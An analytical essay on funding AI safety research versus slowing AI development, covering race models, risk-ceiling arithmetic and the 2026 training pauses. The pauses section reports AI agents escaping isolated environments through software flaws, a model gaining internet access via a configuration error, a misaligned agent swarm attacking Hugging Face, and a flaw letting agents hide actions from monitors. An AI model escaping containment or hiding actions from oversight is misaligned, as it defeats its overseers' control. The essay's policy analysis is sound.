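*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms compete, each puts a larger share into speed. If enough firms compete, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

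Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in this model, but the effect on risk changes direction at the same number of firms. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that extra resources can leave room for safety when there are few firms. In a crowded race, they may raise the risk. Funding a new, well-intentioned company adds a competitor, although the model suggests that a public project that puts safety before speed could make private firms more cautious. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can also slow firms down, because they may hold back to learn from a rival's experience.

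Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what happens when computing power becomes cheaper or dearer. Developers divide it between performance and safety, and the odds that a developer avoids a disaster are

s = A × X^α × p^(−θ)

Here X is the computing power a developer devotes to safety, A is how productive that computing power is, and α is how strongly safety responds to more of it. p is performance, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Performance similarly grows with computing power, with exponent β. If all developers are alike, more expensive computing power makes a disaster less likely only when θ is greater than α/β.

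For example, suppose a developer has odds of 9 to 1, or a 10% risk, and α and β are both one half. Doubling its computing power for both purposes raises the risk to 13.6% if θ is 2, but lowers it to 8.5% if θ is one half. The effect of Charles Jones's suggested tax on GPUs to pay for safety research also depends on θ. If θ is low, making chips more expensive would raise the risk, and the research would have to offset that increase before it could reduce the risk overall. Nobody has measured θ for the systems that matter.

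Jensen and colleagues also find that subsidizing a single developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often makes everyone less safe, because the rivals neglect safety to keep up. A large enough subsidy makes everyone safer, because the rivals can no longer compete and the winner can be careful without losing its lead. That result assumes that developers value winning rather than having advanced AI sooner for its own sake. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer for many sets of values but did not prove them.

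Giving a careful company chips for safety research only might not avoid the problem, because the company could then move its own chips from safety to capability. According to Gan, Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and plans its use as a whole rather than by individual workload.

Even free safety research can give reckless companies an advantage. The forum post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases P(doom)* argues that cautious companies lose revenue and investment by adopting costly safety measures, and so fall behind reckless ones. This is a fair worry about measures that make a product slower or less useful. Reckless companies will also adopt methods that improve the product, but those methods are the most likely to speed up AI progress. A funder who completely avoids putting cautious companies at a disadvantage will therefore tend to speed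 up AI progress, and vice versa.

### Research that depends on the companies

A company that pays for research on its own models can get a reassuring picture without anyone falsifying a result, because it chooses the questions, decides which models researchers may see, and can leave awkward findings unpublished. Medicine has long had the same problem, and manufacturer-sponsored drug trials favour the sponsor's product more often than other trials do.

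The harm comes when people trust the result too much. Suppose one model in five is dangerous. If an independent tester passes every safe model and one dangerous model in ten, a model that passes has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. If a tester who is anxious to keep the contract passes every safe model and half of the dangerous ones, that chance rises to 11%. A regulator that believes the second tester is independent accepts more than four times the risk it thinks it does.

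No one has made a comparable measurement of bias in AI safety research, but the conditions for bias exist. METR needed Anthropic's permission to investigate the company, and Anthropic then redacted key evidence. Some philanthropic money is also tied to an AI company. The OpenAI Foundation, which has a stake in OpenAI, may provide about 14% of this year's identified total. Independent safety researchers have a financial interest in the answer too, since their grants would shrink if the danger turned out to be small.

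Still, company research has produced plenty of results that embarrass the companies. Anthropic reported break-ins by its models and acknowledged that its own audits had failed to predict them. Company researchers also have access to models and records that outsiders lack, so refusing to use their work would mean knowing less. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggests that governments and philanthropists consider which institutions are well placed to do each kind of research, and gives universities studying the inner workings of models as an example. Independence matters more when judging whether a particular model is safe enough to release, and testers should be paid by someone who gains nothing from the release.

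### How much lost time cancels the benefit

Take a programme that removes 0.35 percentage points of risk, the most favourable estimate above for $1 billion, but brings superintelligence one month nearer. It does net harm if a month's delay is worth more than 0.35 points. More generally,

net fall in risk = b − m × v

where b is the risk the programme removes, m is the number of months it brings superintelligence nearer, and v is the value of a month's delay, with b and v in percentage points.

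The two models of research used earlier give very different values for v. In Gan's calibration, eight months of ordinary safety work halve all later hazard, so one month cuts it by about 8%, which lowers a 10% risk by 0.8 percentage points. In Owen Cotton-Barratt's formula, losing a month means losing only what other funders would have spent in it, about $250 million. With superintelligence seven years away, that spending would lower the same risk by 0.013 percentage points.

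| Source of the value of a month | Value of a month, in points | Speed-up that cancels 0.35 points | Speed-up that cancels 0.05 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's rate of learning | 0.8 | About 2 weeks | About 2 days |
| Cotton-Barratt's formula, seven years | 0.013 | About 27 months | About 4 months |

The last column uses the more realistic estimate for $1 billion, which assumes that others go on spending. If the programme has a one in twenty chance of producing something that saves developers a month, the expected loss is 0.04 points at Gan's value, which would cancel most of the 0.05-point gain. At Cotton-Barratt's value, the loss would hardly matter.

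Gan's value applies to the period when AI is rapidly taking over its own development and safety research is assumed to be very productive. An advance that shortens this period by a month removes a month of research when time is most valuable, whereas one that only starts the period a month earlier removes a month of present-day research, which is probably worth much less. This is a reason to be especially careful with grants to automate safety research, because agents that can do it well may also be good at capability research.

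However, the value of extra time depends on what people do with it. Gan shows that if safety research yields no new knowledge and some of the danger accumulates month by month, moving computing power from capability to safety raises the total hazard, because each dangerous stage lasts longer. How the time is used also matters for proposals to slow development.

### Tests before funding and warning signs afterwards

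| Possible harm | Ask before funding | Watch for afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The result speeds up AI | Would a company pay for this because it makes a better product? | Product teams adopt it before safety teams do |
| The people speed up AI | Where did the group's previous staff and students go? | Most of them move to capability research |
| Scores would have risen anyway | Does the method help when the underlying model stays the same? | Scores rise only when a larger model comes out |
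| Companies take more risk | Could the result justify a release or training run that would otherwise wait? | A company cites it when it shortens testing |
| Only careful companies use it | What would it cost the least careful developer to adopt? | Reckless rivals gain customers from companies that adopt it |
| False assurance | Can the researchers publish bad news without permission? | Unfavourable findings disappear or arrive late |
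| Leaks | Would the findings help someone to build a weapon? | Details spread beyond the people who need them |

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes that safety research should try to avoid improving general capabilities at all. Applying this standard to every grant would exclude too much. For example, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that having models write out their reasoning improved their performance and also made them easier to oversee. It recommends measuring how much performance a safer design loses and trying to reduce that loss. A sensible compromise is to ask applicants to report the effect on both safety and capability, and to require a stronger case for safety when the gain in capability is large.

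These checks are of little use if the funder can't stop. *When is AI safety research harmful* includes the argument that funders should continue when in doubt, because it is easier to stop a research programme than to start one. A commenter replied that once people earn their living from something, it can be very hard to stop, especially if only experts in it can judge its value. This fits AI safety well, since the people best able to review a grant often receive similar ones. But researchers also need stable funding, as the experience of American medical research showed. A funder can support people for several years while releasing money for each method in stages, with written conditions for ending that funding and at least some reviewers from outside the field.

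## Comparing research funding with slowing development

A government worried about extinction can pay for research, slow AI development, or both. Proposals for slowing down range from a treaty forbidding superintelligence to one company's promise to wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve the next. They differ in cost and in how much they rely on research.

### Halting, pacing or carrying on

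MIRI wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would stop dangerous advances in capability but let people keep using today's safe applications. Scher says in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that the treaty would have to be global because superintelligence could threaten everyone wherever it was built. The national ban that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed would therefore not be enough by itself.

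The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, also asks for a prohibition, to be lifted only when there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build superintelligence safely, and strong public support. Reaching that agreement would take research. MIRI expects alignment research to fail in the few years it thinks are left, but someone who agrees could still expect the research to succeed over several decades. Supporters of a halt therefore have a reason to fund research too.

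The July 2026 letter from AI companies' employees asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet (Fortune, 2026).

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in AI development. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He saw little point in the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023, because he thought studying the models of that time to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

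The AI Futures Project would go much further. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Semafor describes the plan as a temporary pause in frontier research that the United States and China would agree on.

President Trump rejects a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Jensen Huang of Nvidia supports him. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that the industry doesn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. All three could still support safety research, but if nobody slows down, that research has to be ready by the time the fastest company reaches superintelligence.

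### Why delay and research may need each other

Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is four years away and a workable method of alignment needs six years of research at present funding. A bigger budget that speeds up the work by a quarter cuts the research time to 4.8 years, which is still too long. A one-year delay without the bigger budget gives researchers five years, but they still need six. With both, they need 4.8 years and have five, so they finish in time.

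Delay can do harm if nobody learns anything during it. Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the companion to the paper on computing power, separates two kinds of danger, following Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. One builds up with every month that people operate a risky model. The other comes from each step to a more capable model, however long the step takes. Slower development adds months of the first kind and leaves the second unchanged. Gan credits this way of adding up the risk to a 2026 paper by the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner.

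The benefit of a short pause, per month, is therefore

v = m × A − w

where m is the fraction of later hazard that a month's research removes, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of running the present model for another month. Gan uses the same 18-month scenario as before, with a 75% risk of losing control at full speed. At the start, m is about 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so v is 0.117. A one-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to about 72%.

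By month 16, the same pause would do more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. If research produces no new knowledge (m = 0), a rule that cuts capability research from 50% to 7.7% of computing power, stretching the 18 months to 30, raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points.

People who favour pacing disagree about when to do it. The AI Futures Project most wants to slow the later stages, when AI would be more dangerous but also better at helping with alignment. Gan reports that Bostrom's 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also allows that a later pause could be worth more. In Gan's main scenario, though, starting at once is best. A year's pause that moves capability researchers' computing power to safety cuts the risk from 75% to 15%.

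Gan also tests a case that favours waiting, in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of what researchers learn early stops being useful. The best time to start the pause is then month nine, which leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for starting immediately. Pausing early is therefore only slightly riskier even in that case, whereas a government that plans to pause late may miss its chance.

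### A monthly ceiling on risk

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four ways for the US government to slow its own companies:

1. Stop improving the most capable models for a while, for instance by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
2. Require companies to use at least, say, 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research.
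3. Allow AI research to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. Limit the existential risk that each company may create in a month, for example to 1%.

The second option would also fund a lot of research. A quarter of Anthropic's computing costs would be about $4.5 billion a year, roughly six times the estimate above for its present safety work. To discourage companies from relabelling capability research as safety research, the AI Futures Project proposes making them publish the code and results of nearly everything they do with the safety share. A company that used it for capability research would then be funding work its competitors could use. The Project suggests starting at about 5%, so that little harm would result even if companies misused all of it.

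It considers the fourth option the best, if governments could make it work. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk each company poses in the coming period, and the company would have to stay below the limit. It could do so by slowing down, but also by withdrawing a suspect model or choosing a safer design.

A limit of 1% a month is less strict than it sounds. If a company stays exactly at the limit, the risk after n months is

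1 − 0.99^n

which comes to 16.5% after 18 months. With three companies, each adding its own 1%, the total is 42%. That is close to the AI Futures Project's example, in which the limit reduces a 75% risk of an AI takeover to about 40%. But if the slowdown stretched the 18 months to 30, three companies at 1% a month would create a 60% risk. To end at 40%, each would have to average less than 0.6% a month.

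The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a risk of one percent a month is high. American aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. One percent a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, or about 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the possible outcomes include extinction.

The limit also depends on assessors being able to measure the risk. They would have the same trouble as everyone who has published a p(doom), and billions of dollars would depend on their estimates. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Shares of computing power are a cruder target, but an auditor can check them with much less guesswork.

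### When a government can promise both safety and speed

A government might want to promise its citizens that the monthly risk will stay below a ceiling, and its generals that no stage of AI development will arrive more than a year late. Gan shows that the government can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough.

The scenario limits the hazard to 4.9% a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without safety research, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times too high, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If companies used all their computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, or about 17 months in total. Researchers have 30 months before the deadline, 18 at full speed plus a year's delay. To meet it, research must be at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

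Even that is too optimistic, because companies also need some computing power to build the next models. Gan describes a policy that works from 69%. For the first year, companies do only safety research. By the end of that year their computing power has quadrupled, so they can use an eighth of it to do the development they would have done a year earlier with half of what they had then, and use the rest for safety research.

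| What a month of ordinary safety research achieves | Can the government keep both promises? |
|---|---|
| Removes less than about 4.8% of later hazard | No, under any policy |
| Removes between 4.8% and 5.8% | Unknown |
| Removes more than about 5.8% | Yes, with a year of safety research first |
| Removes 8.3%, the value Gan assumes | Yes, with seven and a half months of safety research first |

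At the 5.8% threshold, the policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, but customers receive nothing for 30 months. Few AI companies could survive that without public money. At the 8.3% threshold, the policy that reduces services least deprives customers of about half of the services they would have received over two years, and 4.1% over five.

The 8.3% figure is a judgement, and if it is too high, a government that insists on the ceiling will have to accept a longer delay. Under Gan's rule for enforcing the ceiling, the delay would be 25 months if research is half as productive as assumed, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A rival that needs a year to catch up would overtake long before either delay ended.

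Measuring how well safety methods carry over to stronger models would be valuable even to someone who mainly wants to slow development. If the methods carry over well, a government could promise more safety with less delay; otherwise, it would have reason to think that a one-year delay is not enough and that it needs an agreement with its rivals.

### The case against delay

If advanced AI would save lives, delaying it would mean that some people die who could have been saved. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Bostrom's subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, refers to people whose survival may depend on when advanced AI arrives.

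About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, which is far more than anyone can promise. A year's delay would then have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to save as many people alive now as would die because of the delay. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, a cut of 0.075 points would be enough.

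The two earlier models of research lead to different conclusions about whether a one-year delay is worthwhile. If the risk starts at 10%, a year of research at the rate Gan assumes lowers it by about 6 percentage points, which easily justifies the delay. In Owen Cotton-Barratt's formula, with superintelligence seven years away, another year of spending lowers the risk by only about 0.15 points. That would justify the delay if AI prevented a tenth of deaths, but not if it prevented all of them. Anyone who also counts future generations should accept more delay, because those generations would lose little from a one-year delay but everything from extinction.

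AI might also protect people from other dangers, such as engineered diseases. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, attributes to Bostrom the worry that AI development could become taboo, and that people would then lose its benefits and face other existential risks without it. The group responds that a pause should have clear conditions for ending it. Such conditions would help, but a treaty that took years to negotiate could be hard to end even after researchers had met them.

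A third worry is that companies could advance very suddenly after a pause if they keep buying chips while they are not allowed to train new models. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, and the AI Futures Project has the same concern about international agreements. Gan finds that a sudden advance could also help, because companies would spend less time at each dangerous stage. In the scenario, an early year-long pause in which nobody learns anything still lowers the risk by 4.7 points for this reason. But this result assumes that a fast step is no more dangerous than a slow one, which people who worry about sudden advances doubt.

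### Rivals who do not stop

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China and to protect American models from theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

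The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States, but would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped development. Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and methods, so a halt in the United States would slow them too. Poor security also weakens the case for racing, because China might steal a superhuman model soon after an American company built it. If American companies slowed down and used the time to improve security, their lead could even grow.

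The blogger thezvi thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei believes, and in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause if every relevant country joined. If he would, the obstacle is diplomacy, and a funder could help by paying for ways to verify an agreement. If he wouldn't, he needs to explain why he is confident that developers can build superintelligence safely, since competition with China could no longer be the reason to continue.

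Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's first essay an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance. But the same month, the Chinese and American governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is far easier to agree on than inspections of each other's data centres, so the agreement is weak evidence about the chances of a treaty.

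Funding research on verification could make a slowdown more likely. The AI Futures Project wants governments and companies to develop devices that monitor data traffic between chips, and ways to modify data centres so that they can run existing models but not train new ones. Verification would also require a way to find secret data centres. This work needs hardware engineers more than alignment researchers, so it would not compete much with alignment research for scarce staff.

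### What the pauses of 2026 achieved

OpenAI and Anthropic have already tried short pauses. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside hacking tests and suspended some riskier training exercises for several weeks.

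About three weeks after OpenAI started its largest training run, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training again, for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company had teams of agents try to break out of their isolated environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

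One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the code in February without realising that the flaw was a security problem, and had not released a new version. The pause also helped people outside OpenAI. The article also reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a separate review, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, one of which would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers have not checked the fixes.

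Anthropic's next delay was longer. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. No incident had prompted the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) says that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months and was moving more than 100 others. It was also revising its training exercises and data to improve alignment, while small-scale research and development continued. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems.

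These pauses show that companies can stop for a few days or weeks and use the time well. But most of the gains they reported were in security, which is easier to improve in 11 days than a model's goals. Even at the rate Gan assumes, 11 days of ordinary safety research would remove about 3% of later hazard, and six weeks about 11%. A 10% risk would fall by about 0.3 or 1.1 percentage points, and only if every company stopped and shared what it learned.

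Outsiders also cannot check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original training date and the delay, and that the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic kept releasing products, including new models on 9 November. The blog accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement would be a legal risk. Embedded evaluators could confirm such dates, but thezvi says companies are not giving them the full access they promised.

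Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks development has to stop completely, and compares Amodei's proposal to driving slightly slower in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to become overwhelmingly capable. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because companies could continue their research with older models while they waited.

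The longer waits would take at least the whole year that the AI Futures Project thinks the United States can spare. Anthropic is unlikely to wait that long if its competitors don't, which is a good argument for a law. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing and that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift. Anthropic says it will delay training again if its safety work is not ready in January. That decision will be a better test than the first delay because the company will have to judge its own progress while its rivals keep working.

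### Choosing a mix

The table uses the three timelines from earlier. A high research return means another year of work would remove a large share of the remaining risk. An agreement counts as likely if there is a reasonable chance that every country able to build superintelligence would accept inspections in time. The recommendations are judgements. A funder who is unsure which row applies should favour work recommended in several rows, such as testing whether methods carry over to stronger models and developing ways to verify an agreement.

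| Timeline | Research return | Enforceable agreement | Suitable mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short: by the end of 2028 | High | Likely | Pause early and move computing power and staff to alignment; fund teams that can start now |
| Short | High | Unlikely | Fund the same teams; require waiting periods and safety shares at home, for as long as the lead over rivals allows |
| Short | Low | Likely | Put most effort into a halt and its verification; fund a few very different approaches to alignment |
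| Short | Low | Unlikely | Fund security, outside testing and emergency shutdown plans; keep seeking an agreement; avoid long delays in which nobody learns anything |
| Middle: 2030 to 2035 | High | Likely | Train researchers now; prepare to slow down before AI can automate its own development |
| Middle | High | Unlikely | Expand research steadily; save the limited time that a lead allows for the most dangerous period |
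| Middle | Low | Likely | Build verification first, then halt before AI automates its own development; use the time to look for better methods |
| Middle | Low | Unlikely | Fund diplomacy and verification to make an agreement more likely; stop funding methods that fail on each new model |
| Long: after 2040 | High or low | Either | Fund basic research and institutions steadily; develop verification, but don't pay the cost of a slowdown yet |
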